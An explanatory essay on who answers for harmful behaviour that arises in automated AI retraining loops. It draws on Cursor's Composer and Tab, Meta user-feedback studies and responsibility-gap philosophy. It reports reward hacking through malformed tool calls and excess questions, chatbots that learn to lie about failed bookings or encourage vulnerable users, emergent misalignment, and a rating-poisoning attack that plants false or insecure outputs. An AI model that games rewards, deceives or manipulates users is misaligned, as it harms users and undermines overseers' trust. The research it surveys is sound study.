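# Who answers for behaviour that emerges from automated retraining

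## Automated retraining loops and why nobody approves each update

An automated retraining loop is a pipeline that repeatedly collects data from an AI model in use, trains the model on that data and releases the result, with little or no human decision in any single round. Companies run these loops because user reactions are plentiful and help show what a product should do. Suppose a coding assistant retrains on the reactions of the programmers who use it. On Monday it shows a warning before it deletes a security check. That night the pipeline releases a new version, and on Tuesday the assistant deletes a check without warning, because warnings had tended to annoy people and training had made them rarer. Customer records leak as a result. Engineers built the pipeline and a manager paid for it, but nobody decided to remove the warnings or reviewed the version that dropped them, which raises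 the question of who should answer for the leak.

### What retraining changes

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Transformer's early 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network produces useful outputs. Changing the weights changes how the model behaves. Here, an update means one new version of the weights that a retraining loop releases, which engineers also call a checkpoint.

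Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a much smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. Developers of chat models do this in large blocks before release, and a user's praise during a chat does not itself change the weights.

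Online learning drops that separation and trains the model on data from its use as the data arrive. A textbook chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, treats it as one form of incremental retraining, in which each round starts from the existing weights. Incremental retraining is quick but risks "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of older abilities when new training overwrites the weights that held them. Retraining from scratch costs more but avoids biases that build up over many small updates, so many organisations alternate between the two. According to the chapter, common engineering tools let a monitoring alarm start incremental retraining automatically. An organisation can therefore set up a retraining loop by configuring a tool, without anyone having argued for one.

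Chatbot memory features usually work by looking up stored text from a user's earlier conversations, which, unlike retraining, doesn't change the model's weights.

### One round of a loop

The fullest public accounts of a running loop come from Cursor, which makes coding tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the retraining of Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes the retraining of Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit.

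A round of retraining begins with software in the user's editor recording what people do with the model's output. For Composer, one round takes in billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from interactions with the current version. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject the suggestions it shows them.

The pipeline then turns this behaviour into a reward signal, the number that training is meant to increase. The Tab engineers give a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show suggestions when p is above 0.25 and withhold them when it is below. The real formula also accounts for the size of a suggestion, among other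 things. In the example, the human decision is the choice of 0.75 and 0.25, which applies to every round of retraining until somebody revises it.

Next the algorithm calculates how each weight should move and applies the change. The new version must then pass a release gate, an automatic test that comes before release to users. Composer's gate is a set of test suites, including the company's own CursorBench, that check for significant regressions. If the results are good, the new version goes live and begins to generate the data for the next round. The whole process takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues write that they can release "as often as every five hours", so that is the fastest pace and perhaps not the usual one. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes an hour and a half to two hours.

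Neither account specifies whether a person approves each update. People do monitor the process, though. Cursor's engineers stepped in when Composer learned ways to earn reward without doing better work.

### How much a person decides

Under per-update sign-off, a named person approves each version before it reaches users. Most frontier chat models still ship in roughly this way, as named releases that people have tested. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn, Will Our Regulations Be Able to Keep Up?*, observed in December 2025 that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. A month or so later, *Transformer* reported that developers freeze a frontier model's weights once they deploy it. Named releases remained the norm through 2026. The evidence for sign-off is indirect, since published test results show that people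 examined a version but seldom show who approved it. Approval also does not guarantee a good result. OpenAI's staff approved the GPT-4o update of April 2025, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

In a looser arrangement, the release gate approves updates while people watch the results and intervene when something looks wrong. Cursor's two loops work this way, at least as the company presented them. Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that the product is now called Grok Build. The published accounts of the loops predate both changes, so their present state is less certain.

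In the loosest arrangement, the model learns continuously and has no discrete releases for a reviewer to approve. The nearest familiar example is the social media feed, which adjusts to its users' interests in real time. Language models may come to work this way too. Google's Titans design keeps a core model's weights fixed but attaches a small module that updates its own weights during use. A later Google design, Nested Learning, mixes fast-changing and slow-changing layers. An article in Transformer describes both as early work, and the model built on Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's. In the same article, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that safety tests done before deployment may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning afterwards. This concern also applies to gated loops, though less strongly, because even a full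 safety review covers only the version reviewed.

### xAI's weekly updates

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has advertised a faster pace of updates for its Grok models. When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, Musk said that "almost every day it will get better", according to KSL's *Elon Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot, claims it outperforms rivals*. That July, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X, xAI said in a statement carried by CBS News that X's millions of users had helped it quickly find where the model's training needed work. On 17 February 2026, Musk announced a public beta of Grok 4.20 that would improve every week, with release notes each time. The most detailed report of that promise is *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), from the blog of BASENOR, a shop for Tesla accessories. BASENOR's follow-up, *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), reports that Musk confirmed the weekly pace on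 18 March. The blog's claim that the model learns from use without full retraining is a guess based on the pace of the releases.

xAI's own technical documents give the weekly updates no support. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a summary of safety tests, appeared on 7 April, seven weeks after the beta began. It describes a conventional sequence of training stages and reports results for the "final deployed checkpoint" unless it notes otherwise. If a new version did arrive each week, the card leaves the earlier ones undescribed. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), which cover the service that xAI sells to software developers, list Grok 4.20 in March, 4.5 in July, 4.6 in August and 4.7 in September, with no weekly versions between them. The notes have gaps, however. They omit Grok 4.3, which appears in a comparison chart in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), so their silence about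 weekly updates is weak evidence that none happened.

User data do reach Grok by at least one route. The Grok 4.6 card discloses supplemental training on anonymised records of work in Cursor, but this training preceded a named release, and the card again reports tests of the final version. More broadly, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data.

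There is a record of Musk's promise but not of an automated loop behind it. A team of engineers could ship an improvement every week and approve each one by hand, which would take 104 hours a year at two hours per review.

### What a signature would cost

The same calculation gives a larger number at Cursor's pace. A five-hour cycle that never pauses produces 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 updates a day, or about 1,750 a year. At two hours of review each, that comes to about 3,500 hours, roughly the working year of two full-time reviewers. A real rota would need more people, because updates also finish at night and at weekends. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is four or five people. Tab's shorter rounds could yield 12 to 16 updates a day, enough to keep one or two such desks busy. This is a small staff for a product that answers hundreds of millions of requests a day, so the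 cost of reviewers alone does not explain why nobody approves each update.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that reviewing an update takes two hours. That is enough time to read test results and sample some outputs, but far too little to repeat the work behind a system card, which involves outside testers and thousands of hostile prompts. At twenty hours per update, the total rises to 35,000 hours and about twenty reviewers, and cost becomes a serious objection.

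Delay is a separate problem, which comes from the mathematics of the training method. Tab learns by a policy gradient, a rule for working out which way to move the weights. In its standard form the rule is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, s for the situation (the state of the user's code), a for the model's action, R for the reward that followed, and π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the model takes that action in that situation. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned, averaged over many actions. The average, E, has to be taken over actions of the current model. Once an update changes the weights, the old records describe the behaviour of a different model. Engineers call fresh records on-policy and outdated ones off-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training of Composer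 would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

A two-hour review turns a five-hour cycle into a seven-hour one. The company can pause training during the review, which keeps the data fresh but cuts the number of updates from about 1,750 a year to 1,250. Or it can keep training on data from a version it is about to replace. The delay is a real drawback, but a company could choose to accept it with either option. Cursor itself accepts data that are only "almost-fully" on-policy, and statistical corrections exist for slightly outdated records.

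The more important reason is that a reviewer can learn very little from a single small update. Jackson and colleagues call their training objective noisy and say it needs large batches of data before progress is visible. In their comparison tests, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. A reviewer would not notice differences that small by reading outputs.

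Harmful changes can be just as small. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 1 time in 100, and each update raises that rate by 1% of its current value. A reviewer who reads 200 responses from each version should expect 2 harmful ones before the first update and 2.02 after it, so approving each update is reasonable. After a hundred updates, or three weeks at the five-hour pace, the rate has reached 2.7 in 100. A person would have approved every update without preventing the increase. An organisation can instead set approved limits in advance, which define the range of changes the loop may make without fresh approval.

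### Four senses of responsibility

Being responsible for the leaked records in the invented case can mean several things. It can mean having contributed to the leak. The engineers who wrote the reward formula, the many users whose irritation fed into it, and the programmer who accepted the edit are among the many people who did. It can also mean having had the duty to keep harmful updates from reaching users. A person can have that duty without having caused anything, and if the company never assigned the loop to anyone, perhaps nobody has it.

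Customers and regulators may want to know who has to explain what happened. That person needs access to the training records and an understanding of the reward, and can owe an explanation without being at fault. The last question is who must pay or be punished. The company or its insurer often pays, while an individual employee can be dismissed or fined.

These senses can easily apply to different parties. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software firm that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually retrains it until it discriminates illegally. The agent caused the change without intending it and could hardly have detected it. The developer knows most about such models but no longer controls this one. Wilf-Townsend finds no obvious party to hold liable. A loop like Cursor's is easier in one respect,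 because a single company collects the data, sets the reward and releases the updates. That company has both the knowledge and the control, even if no employee has enough of either.

An organisation can decide in advance who has a duty to oversee a retraining loop, who must explain its results and who bears some of the consequences, but who caused a result is a matter of fact. An accountable owner is a named person who must explain the loop's results, has the authority to change or stop it, and faces consequences for neglecting that duty. Without that authority, the owner would be blamed for releases they could not prevent.

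## How a loop produces behaviour that nobody chose

An owner can explain a harmful update only if someone can trace the behaviour to its cause. In a retraining loop, the cause is often an ordinary engineering decision about what to record, discard or count as success. Training strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward signal, including behaviour the engineers never considered. When a model raises the signal in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking. The clearest public examples from a live loop come from Cursor's Composer.

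### Two shortcuts in Composer

Cursor has not published the formula that turns programmers' reactions into Composer's reward. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said the live loop uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. He declined to describe the reward signal behind Composer 2's main training. By Cursor's own measures, the loop works. The company's A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions, showed 10.3% less delay in responses, as well as the small gains in surviving edits and the small drop in dissatisfied replies.

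Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways in which Composer gained reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Some calls are malformed and fail. Cursor's engineers originally discarded the records of these calls, a natural way to treat data that look like noise. Composer then learned to make malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because they never brought a negative reward.

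Training made broken calls more common even though their records were discarded. The likely reason is that the probabilities of a model's possible actions must add up to one. Suppose that on very hard tasks the model makes a proper attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. Most attempts fail and are penalised, so training makes attempts rarer. Broken calls are discarded without a penalty, so their share grows as the share of attempts shrinks. If training halves the odds of an attempt five times, the ratio of attempts to broken calls falls from 98:2 to about 3:2, and the model makes a broken call two times in five. The engineers' remedy was to keep the broken calls and count them as negative examples. They don't explain how they noticed the problem.

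The other shortcut Composer learned was to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question could not. Some of these questions are desirable, since a good assistant should check what an ambiguous request means. But because of a quirk in the reward formula, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited, and editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues credit the monitoring rather than the release gate.

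They argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also makes it harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users complain. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be a better model. The broken calls show how much this argument depends on that condition. A programmer might have been furious about a failed call, but the pipeline discarded the record containing the complaint.

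The clarifying questions also point to a weakness in the A/B figures. If a model attempts only safe edits, more of its edits will survive and it may annoy fewer people, so both satisfaction measures could improve while the model does less work. The share of responses in which Composer edited anything is a cruder measure than these two, but it would have shown the problem.

Cursor sees similar problems in simulated training, before a model reaches users. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and no other tool. Staff watch for such habits and occasionally add a reward to correct them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that had to rebuild a feature missing from a codebase. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and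 in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Staff found these workarounds with the help of monitoring tools that run on AI agents. Correcting such behaviour usually means adding or changing a term in the reward, which gives the model something new to exploit in the next round of training.

### When users reward the wrong thing

Composer's shortcuts came from faults in how engineers processed user reactions. A loop can also go wrong when it processes the reactions faithfully, because people reward things that are bad for them or for the product.

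Han, Chen and colleagues tested this on Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart, and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They built three versions of the chatbot, with the heart score weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and had each answer at least a million user prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3.

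The aggressive version also said goodbye more often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said "bye" at every turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to give hearts as they leave a conversation, so the model learned to produce the kind of message that comes at the end of one. Per million replies, the aggressive version received about 280 more hearts and said "bye" in about 20,800 more replies, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

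A release gate would not necessarily have stopped this. Han and colleagues recommend checking the predicted heart score before release, alongside other checks, because it had a correlation of 0.95 with the real heart rate across ten earlier versions, none of them trained directly on hearts. On its own, this check would have passed the aggressive version with the highest mark of the three. A gate that measures only the quantity being trained can confirm that training improved that quantity but cannot detect training's other effects.

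Another Meta team reached a more cautious view of user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The process was slower than an automated loop, and people reviewed each version before release. Version 12 was optimised too hard for its reward model's scores. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. On internal testers' conversations the figure was only 43.7%, and the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% when the version went live. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

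Nie and colleagues also found that thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often give them at the end of a chat, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and flattery led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Users also tend to rate the final answer rather than a clarifying question. Training on these ratings would therefore teach a model to ask too few questions. Composer's reward had the opposite effect, though neither team set out to change how often its model asked questions.

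The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, takes the opposite view, that direct user feedback reduces reward hacking because it removes the reward model, an imperfect stand-in for the user. In live tests, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, against 0.537% with a reward model. Fewer approximations do leave fewer errors to exploit. But the feedback takes viewing time into account, so a system trained on it should be expected to increase viewing time, and the result does not show whether viewers were better off.

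### Singling out a few users

Average ratings can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about urges, such as the urge to use drugs or commit violence. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. Even when those few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still advising everyone else properly. The background descriptions of those few users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint.

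Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. A human reviewer would also struggle to detect the harm, because even if every reply to the susceptible users were harmful, a random sample of 200 therapy conversations would contain about four harmful ones, and a sample from the whole product would contain fewer.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful replies. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In a travel-booking task, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk customers out of booking at all, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

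Williams and colleagues chose how the simulated users would react, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. Their experiment shows that a loop can find and exploit a small group of users if that group rewards harmful behaviour, but not how often real groups reward it. Han's live test provides only indirect evidence on this. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where susceptible users would matter most, but the researchers broke the results down by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable each user was.

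### Users who plant content

Some users may want to change the model for everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which an ordinary user gets a model to sometimes produce false or insecure replies, then upvotes them. The user doesn't need access to the training system, because its engineers chose to train on ratings from anyone, in contexts that the rater controls.

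The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated replies, of which the attacker supplied 10%. When asked to choose between two statements about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and up to 65% afterwards. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. General ability hardly changed, so a gate that tests only for that would have passed the altered model.

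Hillel and colleagues found that the number of planted ratings mattered more than their share, contrary to the common assumption that honest ratings will drown out a few bad ones. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that the planted ratings all push the model's weights in one direction, while the ordinary ratings concern other matters and do little to counter them.

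The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In runs of up to 5,000 examples, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge on both the invented animal and the false news. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, only 16% of answers contained the planted claim. The exception was insecure code, where the model switched off a check that confirms a server's identity in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues infer that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact.

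That is the worrying half of the result for a coding assistant. The evidence comes from small open models, though, and commercial products may have defences that the researchers could not test. A large product also gathers far more than 100 ordinary ratings for each planted one, and the 73% figure may not hold at a ratio of one in a million. Limiting each account's contribution would weaken an attack by one user, but not one by many accounts acting together.

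### Narrow training that spreads

In the cases so far, the unwanted behaviour was close to what the loop rewarded. Training can also change behaviour that seems to have nothing to do with it. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) describes such models as arguing for AI dominance and offering unsafe advice. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

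Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank. The misconduct spread again when they replaced the worked examples with a reward for wrong answers. This matters for retraining loops because it shows that a reward can be enough to spread misconduct, even though it is only a number and gives a model far less information than a worked example.

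Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to a pattern of internal activity they named the "toxic persona", which is strongest on text in which morally dubious characters speak. Amplifying the pattern in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the retrained models made such answers rarer. Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that rewarding bad advice strengthens a character who gives bad advice, along with the rest of that character's conduct.

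In mixtures of good and bad examples, misconduct appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was bad. The toxic-persona pattern was noticeably stronger with just 5% bad data, although tests of behaviour still found no misconduct. Training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the damage. A product loop is unlikely to train on mostly bad data, but one that rewards accepted edits will train on any that are insecure, and few companies know what share that is.

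It is less clear whether reward hacking spreads in the same way. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Researchers at Anthropic reported a broader effect in November 2025. They taught a model ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training, and the model went on to deceive and attempt sabotage in other settings. Cursor has reported no such effect from Composer's shortcuts, which were milder and which its engineers corrected.

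### Why one change moves everything else

When engineers try to remove the cause of an unwanted behaviour, the repair can produce another behaviour they didn't expect. Sculley and colleagues at Google summarised the reason in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything". A learning system fits all its weights together, so the right weight for one input depends on which other inputs are present.

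A small example shows the effect. Suppose a reward model predicts user satisfaction S from the warmth of a reply, W, and the number of farewells in it, F, and the best fit is

S = 2W + F

Warm replies tend to contain farewells, and on average F is half of W. An engineer who wants fewer goodbyes removes F from the inputs and refits the model. The best prediction from warmth alone is now

S = 2W + 0.5W = 2.5W

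The reward for warmth has risen by a quarter, although nobody adjusted it. The next update will make the model more effusive, users will react differently, and their reactions will become the training data for the following round. In a loop, the first change therefore keeps having effects after the engineer has finished making it.

Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so that it could no longer favour them directly. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute the rise to the model copying emojis from the conversation history and then amplifying them. That may be right, but the experiment does not rule out that the reward model favoured excited wording, which it could still see and which emojis tend to accompany.

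An owner may therefore find that the change that caused a harm had a different purpose. The goodbyes resulted from a decision to give hearts a weight of 0.3, so someone looking for a decision about goodbyes would not find one.

### What an owner could have foreseen

How much an owner should answer for depends partly on what they could have known before the release. Someone with the available data could have predicted some behaviour in detail, such as the goodbyes. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were already twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart in the training data. A count of common phrases among the rewarded messages would have shown this before training began. The broken tool calls were harder to predict when Cursor met them. But since Cursor published its account in March 2026, any team that discards failed actions from its training data has had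 access to a description of what may follow.

Other behaviour can be foreseen only in general terms. Anyone who runs a live loop knows that the model will find some shortcut to reward, that some users will reward harmful replies, and that a few may try to plant content, but not what forms these will take. Cursor's engineers could hardly have been expected to predict that their model would ask too many polite questions, but they could be expected to track basic quantities such as the editing rate and to have someone look when one of them moved. They caught the problem this way.

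Retraining can also produce behaviour that nobody had reason to look for. Before 2025, a careful engineer who fine-tuned a model on flawed code would have tested its code, but would have had no grounds to ask it about robbing banks. If harm had followed, it would have been a candidate for what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Engineers can no longer plead ignorance of the general risk, because published research has shown that narrow training can change unrelated behaviour. But it is still hard to predict which behaviour will change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was comparatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for.

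The hypothetical coding assistant that stopped warning programmers before it deleted security checks is the same kind of case as the goodbyes. Nobody decided to remove the warnings. But its engineers had chosen a reward that fell when people were annoyed, and they could have learned from their own data that warnings annoyed people. Anyone who put those two facts together could have predicted that the warnings would disappear.

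## Who can fairly be asked to answer

In a real company, one person could easily know one of the two facts needed to predict the missing warnings, and someone else the other. Suppose four people run the coding assistant's retraining loop.

The data lead excludes business customers' sessions from the training data because their contracts forbid such use. Most of the remaining users are students and hobbyists, who have little to protect and dismiss warnings quickly. After months of complaints about pop-ups, the reward designer subtracts a small amount from the reward whenever a user dismisses a message. The gate author writes tests that check whether the model's code runs and whether it contains known security flaws. None of her tests checks that the model warns before it deletes something, because every version so far has done so. The product manager turns on the retraining loop after a month's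 trial in which satisfaction rose and every update passed the gate. Six weeks later, the model has stopped giving warnings. A programmer at a business customer accepts an edit that removes an access check, and the customer's records leak.

A competent colleague would have defended each of these four decisions at the time. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this difficulty the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to assign responsibility by rank or to assign it collectively. Here, the first would blame the product manager for the whole leak, and the second would blame everyone regardless of what they did. Thompson preferred to ask what each person caused and what excuse they have.

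### Causes and excuses

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, works out both questions for large organisations. A person's act or omission ordinarily counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Three of the four clearly meet this test. Without the penalty, the warnings would have stayed; a test for warnings would have blocked the update; and without the loop, there would have been no update. The data lead's case is less clear. Business users might have tolerated warnings better, but there may have been too few of them to change what the model learned.

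The reward designer could reply that any other designer would have added the same penalty. Thompson points out that this excuse passes responsibility to an imagined replacement, who could make the same excuse, and so on until nobody is left to hold responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, without any other sufficient cause, the outcome would not have happened unless the person had acted that way.

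Someone can cause a harm without being at fault, so excuses matter. The data lead can plead compulsion because the contracts barred him from training on the business sessions. Thompson treats such pleas as claims about which options a person had, and the data lead could still have told the reward designer that the remaining sessions came mostly from hobbyists.

The other three can plead ignorance. By Thompson's standard, ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular one. The reward designer has the weakest excuse, because he had just penalised dismissed messages and warnings are messages. The gate author could have asked him which behaviours the new reward discouraged. The product manager understood the reward less well than either of them, but he had the authority to ask for a list of what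 the gate did not test.

This gives four modest faults, none as serious as the leak. Thompson accepts that even the sum of individual errors can fall short of the damage an organisation does. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites Ibo van de Poel and colleagues for a stronger claim, that sometimes nobody can legitimately answer for a particular event. It also borrows his example of pollution, where it makes little sense to hold one person liable for a share of the smog, though others may still criticise that person and policy may still discourage polluting. The hobbyists who dismissed warnings have an even better excuse than the polluter, since few of them would have known that their clicks were used for training.

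Thompson proposes that after a failure, the organisation should appoint particular people to oversee how its parts fit together. They should be independent enough to resist pressure and knowledgeable enough to notice patterns before they cause harm. If they neglect that duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure, however many people contributed to it. He admits that the two requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on colleagues inside it. He also insists that these be new posts created specifically for this oversight.

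### Answering to whom, and for what

A person can be clearly at fault and never have to explain it to anyone. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote, treats public accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

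Each of the four people in the example has a forum. The data lead answers to the company's lawyers for keeping to the contracts. The reward designer answers to the head of customer support for the number of complaints, the gate author to the head of engineering for reliable tests, and the product manager to the executives for growth. The day before the leak, all four could have given a good account of their work, but none would have been asked whether the assistant still warned people.

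A list of names can therefore look complete when it isn't. Under the Australian government's voluntary principles for AI, the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and accountable. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) used these principles to frame interviews with 21 scientists and engineers. The invented company can name someone responsible for every phase, from data to launch, but nobody who answers for how the phases combine.

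Cooper and colleagues suggest auditing each stage of development, not only the finished system, but the same problem limits this remedy. Such audits would help an investigator trace a harm afterwards to the stage where it arose, but here each stage would probably have passed. A sample of hobbyists is harmless with a different reward, and a penalty for dismissed messages might be harmless with a different sample.

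### Excuses that software makes easier

Cooper and colleagues, who include Helen Nissenbaum, build on her 1996 essay describing four barriers to accountability in computing. One is the problem of many hands. Each of the other three is an excuse that someone in the example could use.

Programmers treat bugs as unavoidable, so the gate author can say that no set of tests catches everything. She would be right, but she still chose what to test. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because a statistical model always makes some errors. If a tumour detector is 94% accurate, its makers can present any missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. But people decided to accept that error rate. Likewise, someone chose the threshold for a release gate that passes any update whose scores fall by less than 1%.

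It is also easy to blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. If the reward designer's whole explanation is that "the model learned to drop the warnings", he describes the mechanism accurately but leaves out his own penalty.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which a company claims to own its software but disclaims responsibility for the results. The product manager can point to terms of service that let the company train on the hobbyists' sessions and leave customers to bear the risk of every edit they accept. A court may or may not enforce such terms, but that is a question of liability, which Cooper and colleagues separate from accountability. A company can compensate the customer without anyone explaining why the warnings disappeared.

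### Whether learning machines leave a gap

These excuses all assume that somebody could have done better. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines this is sometimes false. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which takes knowledge of the relevant facts and the freedom to act on them.
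2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control.
4. It is unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias explains that control of an ordinary machine passes from the maker to the user through the operating manual. A user who burns the house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. No manual can list what a learning machine will do. He imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop around the flat because galloping saves its battery, and injures a child. This is reward hacking, described two decades before Composer's broken tool calls. He also thinks the gap in responsibility will widen, because society will not give such machines up.

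The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about how much someone must be able to predict to have control. Matthias means predicting the particular action. In a footnote he dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not guarantee that any one of them won't make a mistake. But people routinely answer for statistical risks. A restaurant owner who leaves chicken out overnight is not excused because he couldn't say which guest would fall ill. If it is enough to foresee the kind of harm, as Thompson holds, Matthias's gap covers only harms of a kind nobody could have foreseen.

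People also have more control over a retraining loop than Matthias allows. He argues that nobody can fully check a machine that learns during operation, because its contents are always changing. But a loop like Cursor's releases separate versions, and the company can test one, hold it back or go back to the previous one. Matthias's argument applies much better to models that learn continuously than to this kind of loop.

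Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides the replies to Matthias into those that doubt the gap exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a serious problem. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* clearly belongs to the first group. Tigard argues that technology has not opened a gap, so he opposes both the pessimists who want to halt such systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap.

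Simpson and Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept some gaps in responsibility. Bridges occasionally collapse with nobody to blame, and society tolerates this if the builders took every reasonable precaution and kept the risk as low as was technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what counts as a reasonable precaution for AI. They also worry that a standard of technical feasibility lets engineers judge their own work, and note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions. This matters for the gate author, who knows better than anyone what tests were feasible and could sincerely believe that she had done enough.

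John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. The title indicates that the argument concerns tragic choices, so it may have some force where every option wrongs somebody, but keeping a warning that irritates hobbyists is not such a choice.

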